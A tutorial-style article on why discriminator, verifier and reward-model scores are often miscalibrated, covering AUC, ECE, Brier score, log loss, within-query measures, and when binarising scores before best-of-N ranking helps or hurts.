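# Why raw model probabilities are poorly calibrated, and when to binarise a discriminator's score before ranking

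## What a ranking needs from a score

A discriminator is a model that scores a candidate, such as an answer, a program or a document, for correctness or quality. Systems built on language models use discriminators to choose among several outputs for the same query. The score often lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but far fewer than 90% of the candidates that score 0.9 may be correct. How much this mismatch matters depends on how the system uses the score.

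In the simplest arrangement, called best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to a question, a discriminator scores each one, and a ranking step returns the answer with the highest score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix plus the price of Hulu and Disney Plus, normally $10 each, with 20% off the pair. He saves $34. One model-written solution overlooked the word "each" and arrived at $42, and a discriminator gave it 0.999. This single case is little evidence of poor calibration, since a score of 0.999 allows for one error in a thousand. If a correct solution in the same batch scored 0.9995, the ranking step would return it, and the inflated score would do no harm. A system that accepted every answer scoring above 0.9 would accept the wrong answer too.

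The usual measure of success for the whole system is top-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the highest-ranked candidate is correct. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call this the success rate and point out that it cannot exceed the share of queries with at least one correct candidate.

### Where the scores come from

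Many discriminators are classifiers. The network produces an unbounded number z, and a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With more than two possible labels, the network produces a number for each label, and a softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs sum to one.

A language model can also serve as the discriminator. Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a solution and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Other judges give a rating on a scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages up to 20 rating levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, so the score is continuous, whereas an ordinary judge gives a whole number.

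Reward models learn from human preferences between pairs of answers, and their scores have no natural range. Training usually models the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x as a sigmoid of the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves these differences unchanged. A single reward, such as 3.2, therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

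### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 are correct. This depends on which candidates are included, so a score that is calibrated for one population can be miscalibrated for another. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a relevance score through Microsoft's advertising system. The average gap between score and observed relevance was under 2 percentage points across all candidate ads, but about 8 points among the ads that passed the filters, although the model was the same. The filters used information beyond the score, and the ads that passed were less relevant than other ads with similar scores.

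Discrimination is the ability to score correct candidates above wrong ones, whatever the numbers mean. Its standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plainer reading. Draw one correct and one wrong candidate at random, with scores S₊ and S₋:

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

Perfect separation gives 1 and coin-flipping gives 0.5. (Usage varies: Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, reserve "discrimination" for measures such as precision and recall that need a threshold, and file AUC under ranking.)

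A score can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a respectable AUC of 0.811 for Microsoft-Decision-1, but also an average gap of 33 percentage points between the model's probabilities and its accuracy. Average scores for correct and wrong answers can show that a score separates the two, but on their own they don't show whether it is calibrated. In *UniScale* (2026), a discriminator's scores over 105,840 samples averaged 0.88 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones. The 0.60 doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated score could produce the same two averages if about 83% of the answers were correct.

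### Why sorting one list needs only the order

Suppose a discriminator scores six answers to one question, of which only A and C are correct. The last two columns show the raw score after two different transformations.

| Candidate | Correct? | Raw score s | Log-odds, ln(s/(1−s)) | s to the power 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.82 |
| B | no | 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.54 |
| C | yes | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.36 |
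| D | no | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.12 |
| E | no | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| F | no | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.00004 |

The raw scores average 0.87, but only a third of the answers are correct. The scores in the last column average 0.31, which is much closer to the true fraction, and the log-odds are not probabilities. All three columns put A first and have the same AUC. Of the eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, only B and C are ranked in the wrong order, so the AUC is 7/8.

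A function g is strictly increasing if s > t always implies g(s) > g(t). Applying g to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, because sorting depends only on which of two scores is larger. Top-1 accuracy and AUC depend only on the same comparisons, so they don't change either. A single discriminator sorting a single list therefore needs no calibration. Narasimhan and Agarwal state in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability* that the true probability of correctness attains the best possible AUC, as does any strictly increasing transformation of it.

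The argument requires every candidate on the list to go through the same function. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores of a shopping site's ranking model into click probabilities. Its correction depends on the search phrase and the user's device but not on the individual item's features, so that items in a listing keep their order. The function must also be strictly increasing, because a flat stretch turns different scores into ties.

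AUC and top-1 accuracy can still disagree about which of two scorers is better. If A and B swap scores in the table, the AUC falls only to 0.75, but the top answer is wrong. If C drops to fifth place instead, the AUC falls to 0.625, but the top answer is still right. This matters for a best-of-N system because it returns only the top answer, while AUC gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

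Good calibration does not guarantee that a discriminator can rank candidates. A discriminator that gives every candidate the base rate, the share of all candidates that are correct, is perfectly calibrated. If the base rate is one third, every candidate scores 1/3 and exactly a third of them are correct. But every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5 and the ranking step picks at random. A discriminator can also rank perfectly while being poorly calibrated, for example by scoring every correct candidate 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49.

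### Uses in which the numbers matter

Many systems accept, reject or escalate a candidate according to whether its score passes a fixed cut-off. If accepting a wrong candidate incurs a loss of c and rejecting a correct one incurs a loss of 1 − c, expected loss is lowest when the system accepts candidates whose probability of correctness exceeds c. Applying that rule directly to the score requires a calibrated score. AUC is no substitute for calibration, because models with the same AUC can have different error rates above the same cut-off. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Mercury Decide and Clef both had an AUC of 0.865. Among answers given a probability of at least 0.90, 7.39% of Mercury Decide's were wrong, more than twice Clef's 3.37%.

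Cut-offs also decide when to stop spending. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a version of best-of-N that stops drawing new answers once the discriminator's score passes a threshold. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best rule for a related problem, in which a cheap reward model screens answers before an expensive check such as running hidden tests. Let h(r) be the probability that an answer with reward r passes the check, let c_gen be the cost of generating and scoring an answer, and let c_ver be the cost of a check. The best policy checks an answer exactly when h(r) exceeds a break-even value τ, which solves

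c_ver · E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · c_gen.

Suppose a fifth of answers pass with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.05, generation costs 1 and a check costs 10. Then τ = 1/3, the policy checks only the promising fifth, and the expected total cost is c_ver/τ = 30. This calculation requires h, the reward translated into a probability. Dughmi and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without h. It uses the rewards only to rank, tries progressively larger pools, and assumes only that a higher reward never means a lower chance of passing. Its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, which is a loose guarantee but holds for every prompt. In their experiments, the algorithm cost 2.9 times less on mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming than the lowest-cost fixed plan with the same success rate. So a cut-off needs probabilities when the system must act on the score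 alone, but the order of the scores may be enough when it can check its choices as it goes.

A system might need to compare candidates across queries, for example to choose which of a thousand answered questions to pass to a person, or which deserve more attempts. Scores that rank candidates well within one list can fail at this. Bajger and colleagues note that common ranking losses are unaffected by any change to the scores that preserves their order, so the resulting scores have meaning only relative to others in the same list. The arbitrary term C(x) in a reward model causes the same problem.

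It also works the other way: a score can compare queries well and be useless within one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, construct two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are correct and all ten score 1; one answer to the second is correct and all ten score 0. Pooled over the twenty answers the AUC is 0.9, and within each question it is 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes down the general relation:

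pooled AUC = λ · (AUC within queries) + (1 − λ) · (AUC between queries),

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same query. In the example λ is 0.18, so the pooled figure hardly registers the failure. Real cases look similar. Bulut rebuilt a published method for predicting from the first few tokens whether a model's reasoning would succeed, and got a pooled AUC of 0.849 and a within-problem AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. For best-of-N, only the within-query figure is relevant, and a pooled AUC on a discriminator's data sheet may consist largely of knowing which questions are easy.

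When a ranking adds scores from several discriminators, it depends on the size of the scores as well as the order each discriminator gives. Suppose candidate X gets 0.9 from one discriminator and 0.2 from another, while candidate Y gets 0.5 from both. X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Raising the first discriminator's scores to the power 20 leaves its own ranking unchanged, but Y then wins by 0.50 to 0.32. Saad-Falcon and colleagues faced this problem in practice with a pool of 33 reward models and language-model judges, because such discriminators can output unbounded numbers, yes-or-no verdicts or points on a rating scale.

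Even when scores share a scale, we still have to choose which quantity to add. Wang and colleagues compare two answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, each measured by the chance of beating a reference answer. The first answer has 0.9 on both, while the second has 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The log-odds sum to about 4.39 for both answers, so adding raw rewards cannot separate them. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of being good on both is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second.

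When a ranking multiplies the score by a value or a cost, the size of the score matters as well as its order. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) describes a search advertising auction that ranks ads by the advertiser's bid per click times the predicted probability of a click, which estimates the value of showing the ad. Suppose one ad has a click probability of 0.04 and a bid of $1, and another has 0.01 and $3. The expected values are 4 cents and 3 cents, so the first ad wins. If a model reported the square roots of those probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities would still be in the right order, but the products would be 20 cents and 30 cents and the second ad would win. Prediction errors also cost money when the order is right. In the simulated auction of *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), each bid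 equals the predicted click probability times a fixed value per click, so when predictions are too high, the bidder pays more for impressions than they return.

Picking the highest score makes this worse. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes two ads that each have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model that predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each with equal chance. The predictions for each ad are right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.55, so the winner's score overstates its click rate on average. The same can happen in best-of-N, where the winning answer may well be the best of the batch even though its score is a poor guide to whether it is good enough to use.

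### Binarising

Binarising a score means picking a threshold t and replacing the score with 1 if it is at least t and with 0 otherwise. This transformation is not strictly increasing, so the guarantee that order is preserved does not apply. With t = 0.9, candidates A to D in the table all get a score of 1, and the ranking step has to break a four-way tie between two correct answers and two wrong ones.

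Published systems differ on whether to binarise a discriminator's score. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), where a discriminator picks the best of several generated images, using the probability of the verdict token instead of a bare yes or no raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.5%. Two other discriminators gained 2.5 and 3.5 points from the same change. Kwok and colleagues found that coarse whole-number ratings tied in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, however, binarise the scores of their many discriminators and treat the results as votes, weighted by each discriminator's estimated accuracy. These choices need not conflict, because sorting one list with one discriminator is a different use from combining many discriminators with incompatible scales. The practical question is which form of the score suits each use: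 the raw number, a probability recalibrated on labelled examples, or a bare yes or no.

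## Measuring whether scores match how often the model is right

Choosing between a raw score, a recalibrated score and a bare yes or no starts with measuring how miscalibrated the raw score is. Model developers seldom publish this information. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. Anyone who uses such a model as a discriminator therefore has to measure its calibration, which requires only each candidate's score and whether the candidate is correct. Each kind of score has to be measured separately, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse.

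### Bins, the reliability diagram and ECE

To measure calibration, we start with a sample of queries like those the system will serve. We generate candidates the way the system does, score each one, and establish which are correct, for example by running tests or comparing them with a known answer. We then sort the candidates into bins of similar score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compute the average score and the share of correct candidates in each bin.

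A reliability diagram groups candidates into bins by score and plots the share correct in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated discriminator has points on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average score rather than at its midpoint, because scores may bunch at one end of a bin. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the diagram does not show how many candidates each bin holds, so the counts should appear beside it.

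The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With N candidates in all, and n_b candidates in bin b, of which a share a_b are correct and whose average score is s_b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − s_b|.

Suppose a discriminator scores 1,000 candidates and uses only three values.

| Score | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
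| 0.95 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.15, so the scores differ from the observed frequencies by 15 percentage points on average. The bins are still in the right order, since those with higher scores have a higher share of correct candidates. Replacing the scores 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 with 0.70, 0.55 and 0.15 would bring the ECE to zero without changing the ranking.

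The average can hide the gap in the bins a system uses. A system that accepts only candidates in the top bin has a calibration error of 0.25. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters.

Chance can also produce gaps. With 400 candidates in a bin, the standard error of a share of 0.70 is about 0.023, so the top bin's gap is far too large to be due to chance. The gap of 0.05 in the bottom bin is nearly three standard errors, but if that bin held only 40 candidates, the same gap would be less than one standard error.

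Published ECE figures often use the model's confidence in its own verdict. A score of 0.10 then becomes a "no" with confidence 0.90. If the true answer is "yes" for 15% of items with that score, the "no" is right 85% of the time. The gap is still 0.05, but the point moves from above the diagonal to below it.

### The Brier score and log loss

ECE measures calibration alone. The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, also rewards a discriminator for telling candidates apart. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one:

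Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − y)².

Lower is better. When all the candidates in a bin share one score, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms. Writing a for the base rate,

Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(s_b − a_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(a_b − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error, with gaps squared. Researchers call it "reliability", although a low value is good. The second is resolution, which grows as the bins' shares of correct candidates move further from the base rate. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and is largest when half the candidates are correct. In the example, the base rate is 0.45 and the terms combine as 0.0305 − 0.0630 + 0.2475 = 0.215.

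Scores from a neural network rarely repeat exactly. If every candidate has its own score, each bin holds one candidate. Lane notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, leaving a calibration term equal to the whole Brier score, so the split no longer isolates calibration. Grouping similar scores first avoids this. Prati and Johari also give a version without bins, which estimates the share correct at each score by isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises.

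A candidate's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln s for a correct candidate and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. The next table shows all the measures for the example, a recalibrated version of it, and a discriminator that gives every candidate the base rate as its score.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
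| Raw (0.95, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.15 | 0.215 | 0.695 | 0.77 |
| Recalibrated (0.70, 0.55, 0.15) | 0 | 0.185 | 0.551 | 0.77 |
| Constant (0.45) | 0 | 0.248 | 0.688 | 0.50 |

The raw discriminator does better than the constant one on the Brier score but slightly worse on log loss. The difference comes from the 120 wrong candidates with a score of 0.95. Each adds −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the total log loss, and together they make up more than half of it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the three-way split holds for every strictly proper score, meaning any measure whose expected value is best only when the stated probability is the true one. This includes both log loss and the Brier score. Here the log-loss version is 0.144 − 0.137 + 0.688, so miscalibration adds slightly more to the raw discriminator's log loss than discrimination subtracts.

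That severity may be unwelcome if some labels are wrong. The wrong cable-bill solution that scored 0.999 would add 6.9 to the log-loss sum but at most 1 to the Brier sum. Lane warns that a single point can dominate log loss, and that some data sets contain wrong labels. If a faulty test marked a correct candidate as wrong, a high score for that candidate would count as a severe error by the discriminator.

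Brier scores from populations with different base rates are not comparable. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of language models on exam questions in several languages. Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.419, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is 0.442 here. The ECE is close to that limit, so the Brier score consists almost entirely of miscalibration. It is low only because the model got most of the Chinese questions wrong, which left little uncertainty. It is safer to compare a Brier score with a(1 − a), the score from always predicting the model's accuracy, a, on the same data.

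### How ECE misleads

The constant score in the table has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE means little without a measure of discrimination, as *JUCAL* (2026) also warns.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 100 candidates with a score of 0.62, of which 78 are correct, and 100 with a score of 0.78, of which 62 are correct. The average score and the share correct are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet both scores are off by 0.16, and the higher-scored candidates are correct less often. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. It also shows that for any choice of bins there is a case with a measured error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. For a recalibrated image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about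 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that.

The number of bins can determine the result. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) compares a predictor that always outputs 1/2 with one that outputs slightly less for one input and slightly more for another. If half of a set of candidates are correct and all of them score 0.5, the ECE is zero. Lowering the wrong ones to 0.499 and raising the correct ones to 0.501 turns a useless ranking into a perfect one. With ten equal bins, which have a boundary at 0.5, this change raises the ECE to 0.499. With 15 equal bins, all the scores fall in the middle bin and the ECE stays at zero.

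ECE on real data is usually less sensitive to the number of bins. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% as the number of bins varied from 10 to 25. A large error usually remains when the bins change, but a difference of one or two percentage points between discriminators may disappear.

Small samples inflate the ECE because it averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated bin of 40 candidates with a score of 0.7 will typically show a gap of about 6 points by chance. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 examples and 15 bins, and consistently got a substantial ECE. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 points, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably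 detect only errors above 10 points. Since coarse bins lower the ECE and small samples raise it, a reported ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of candidates give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width, particularly when most scores crowd near 1. They also propose using as many of these bins as possible without the share correct falling from one bin to the next. When they chose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, this rule agreed with their best estimate of the true error for seven of them, and the standard ECE agreed for three. The rule assumes that higher scores go with higher accuracy, which is one of the things to check for a discriminator. A plain diagram with fine bins is better for finding scores in the wrong order. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural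 Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 bins of equal size and confirmed that their conclusions also held under the Brier score and the likelihood.

Errors can still cancel within a bin, however narrow the bins are. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain in two different weather patterns. It rains on 20% of the days in one pattern and 40% in the other, so the forecast is calibrated overall but wrong for each pattern. Similarly, a discriminator can be calibrated overall while giving 0.7 to answers that are right 90% of the time on easy queries and 50% of the time on hard ones.

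### Pooled measures and measures within a query

All the measures above pool candidates from every query. As Bulut's example showed, a pooled AUC may mostly reflect which questions are easy. ECE, the Brier score and log loss have the same weakness. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question scores 0.95, and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05. With equal numbers of each, the ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.0475, against 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5, yet the scores can't rank the answers to any one question because they all tie. The Brier score is still good because its resolution term counts differences between queries as much as differences within them.

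Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by modifying self-consistency, a method in which a language model answers the same question many times with fresh reasoning and the system returns the most frequent answer. They replaced the plain count with a weighted vote. The model rates its confidence c in each response, the response gets a weight proportional to exp(c/T), and the system returns the answer with the largest total weight. With a very large T, this is equivalent to the plain count. With a very small T, the system returns the answer from the single most confident response.

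The experiment compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence, using nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Within-question discrimination is measured on pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one wrong. It is the share of pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence. The last column gives the saving when the weighted vote uses ten responses.

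| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

On average, ten weighted responses matched the accuracy of 18.6 plain votes, a saving of 46%. The ECE and Brier figures are for the scores after temperature scaling, which recalibrates them with one parameter and keeps their order.

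The confidence method with the best ECE was the least useful, and the one with the best Brier score came third. Only within-question discrimination put all four methods in the right order. That perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four methods and 30% and 31% are nearly tied. ECE's failure is harder to dismiss. It probably happened because a model asked for 0 or 1 outputs 1 almost every time, and recalibration then turns its answers into something close to the constant score. The 52.2% also depends on how ties are counted, since the published formula gives tied pairs no credit, whereas AUC gives them half.

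Even the best of these scores was weak at selecting a response on its own. When the system returned the response with the highest probability of "1" out of ten, its accuracy was 4.5% lower, in relative terms, than the plain vote's. Discrimination of 62% was enough to improve a vote but not to replace it. Discrimination also varied widely, from 53.5% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of questions to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on another, so a value measured in one setting is a poor guide to the value in another.

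*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports the same gap for GPT-5 as a judge choosing among four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The judge's scores, from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. It achieved 21% of the quality improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, a measure Landesberg calls recovery.

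The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar responses. Stronger judges' scores were more informative within prompts. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations, which appeared for all five judges in that sample.

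Queries whose candidates are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing to a within-query AUC. The remaining queries can be averaged in two ways, which can give different results. Pooling the pairs, as Taubenfeld and colleagues do, gives the most weight to queries with a balanced mix of correct and wrong responses. A query with 15 correct and 15 wrong responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 1 correct and 29 wrong contributes 29. Averaging the AUC of each query gives each remaining query the same weight, which is closer to how a best-of-N system works, since it picks one response per query.

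### What to record before choosing a form of score

Each discriminator should have its own reliability diagram, with error bars and the number of candidates in each bin. If one discriminator scores too high and another too low, their pooled diagram may look well calibrated, but a system that adds their scores would still be adding numbers with different meanings. The candidates should be those that reach the ranking step, because filters can spoil calibration, as they did in Microsoft's advertising system.

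The within-query AUC is easier to interpret when recorded with the share of tied pairs and the number of queries that had both correct and wrong candidates. A low AUC with many ties suggests that the scale is too coarse. If there are few ties, it means the discriminator often scores wrong answers above correct ones.

Interpreting top-1 accuracy requires two reference points: the accuracy of a random pick and the ceiling, which is the share of queries with at least one correct candidate. If a random pick is right 40% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a top-1 accuracy of 50% is a quarter of the way from random to the ceiling.

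An evaluation should record the base rate both overall and for each query. The overall rate determines the Brier score that a constant prediction can achieve, and the spread across queries shows how much a discriminator could gain on pooled measures just by recognising easy questions. The evaluation should also keep the raw scores and labels with an identifier for each query, so that every form of the score can be tried on the same candidates. Error bars should come from resampling whole queries, as Landesberg does, because candidates for the same query tend to be right or wrong together.

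## Why trained classifiers state the wrong probabilities

Most classifiers learn by minimising their average log loss, also called cross-entropy, on labelled examples. Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. As Minderer and colleagues point out, this guarantee holds only with unlimited data, and it can fail when the model overfits or has the wrong form. In practice, a discriminator learns from a finite set of examples, and its training labels may not have measured correctness. The candidates it scores may also have a different base rate or look unlike anything in training. Some of these problems distort only the probabilities, while others also put candidates in the wrong order.

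### Confidence that grows after the labels fit

A logit is the number a classifier produces before the sigmoid. Suppose a discriminator gives every correct training example a positive logit and every wrong one a negative logit. Doubling the weights in its last layer doubles all the logits. The verdicts and the ranking stay the same, but the training loss falls because every probability moves closer to its label. Doubling the weights again lowers the loss further.

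In the table below, every training example starts with a logit of 2 in the right direction. New candidates get logits of the same size, but only 90% of those logits are in the right direction.

| Size of logit | Confidence in verdict | Training loss | Accuracy on new candidates | Loss on new candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 90% | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.800 |

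A logit of about 2 is right for a classifier that is 90% accurate, since a probability of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.2. Training pushes the logit higher because the classifier makes no mistakes on the training set, so the loss doesn't penalise the extra confidence.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training label right. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, then produces weights that after t steps are approximately

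w(t) ≈ ŵ · ln t,

where ŵ is the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. The weights grow slowly but without limit, so in the long run the logits after a million steps are about twice as large as after a thousand.

The theorem covers deep networks only in restricted cases, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an image classifier far past the point where training usually stops.

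| Passes through the data | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network's accuracy on new images improved while its log loss more than doubled. Guo and colleagues also found that the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when its log loss got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep an overconfident one.

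Stopping training earlier can improve calibration. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed classifiers with more parameters than examples and some randomness in the labels. If training stops at the ideal time, the stated probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, whereas training to convergence leaves a constant calibration error. The ideal time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. The theory also doesn't settle whether stopping early reduces accuracy. In the setting they studied, it can greatly reduce the data needed for accurate verdicts, but the network in the table kept getting more accurate with further training.

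### Too few examples for the number of parameters

A classifier can be overconfident even if it never fits all its training labels. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved this for logistic regression, where the logit is a weighted sum of d features. They chose favourable conditions: a logistic model of exactly this form generates the labels, and the number of examples n is much larger than d. For a stated probability p above 0.5, they define the calibration error as

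Δ(p) = p − P(label is 1 | score = p).

As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, this error is positive at every p above 0.5. When d/n is small, the error is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as many examples would cut it to about a tenth. Scores below 0.5 are too low by the same argument.

The error arises because a finite sample gives slightly wrong weights. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and θ the angle between them. If the features are independent standard normal variables, the true log-odds of inputs with score p are

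(‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · ln(p/(1−p)) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and Z is a standard normal variable. Suppose both sets of weights have length 2 and the angle is 30 degrees. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, but the true log-odds of these inputs average 1.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87. They also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, so low values pull the average probability down more than high values raise it. The inputs that score 0.9 are in fact positive about 83% of the time.

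*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) bases its correction on the same angle between the fitted and true weights. The larger the angle, the more noise the correction must add to the logits. No such correction can fix the ranking errors that occur when the weights point in the wrong direction. Weights that are only too large don't cause these errors.

Bai and colleagues simulated 100 features with 4 to 100 examples per feature. The classifier was overconfident in every case, and the errors closely matched the theory. It was also overconfident on 25,000 real images with 3,072 features each, although real images do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The result applies to training without a penalty on large weights, and such a penalty usually reduces the error. Bai and colleagues also constructed an alternative to the sigmoid that produces underconfidence,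 but in their simulation this occurred only for scores between 0.50 and 0.51.

### A changed base rate

A score that was calibrated in training can become wrong simply because correct candidates are rarer in use. Let x be everything the discriminator observes about a candidate, and π the base rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | x) / P(wrong | x) = [P(x | correct) / P(x | wrong)] · [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right measures how much more common x is among correct candidates than among wrong ones. If that factor stays the same while the base rate changes from π₀ to π₁, then

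new odds = old odds · [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

If a discriminator trained at a base rate of 50% gives a score of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 10%, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/9, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a discriminator gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and a score of 0.1 to the rest. Among 1,000 candidates at a base rate of 10%, 90 of the 100 correct ones score 0.9, and so do 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the candidates with that score are correct.

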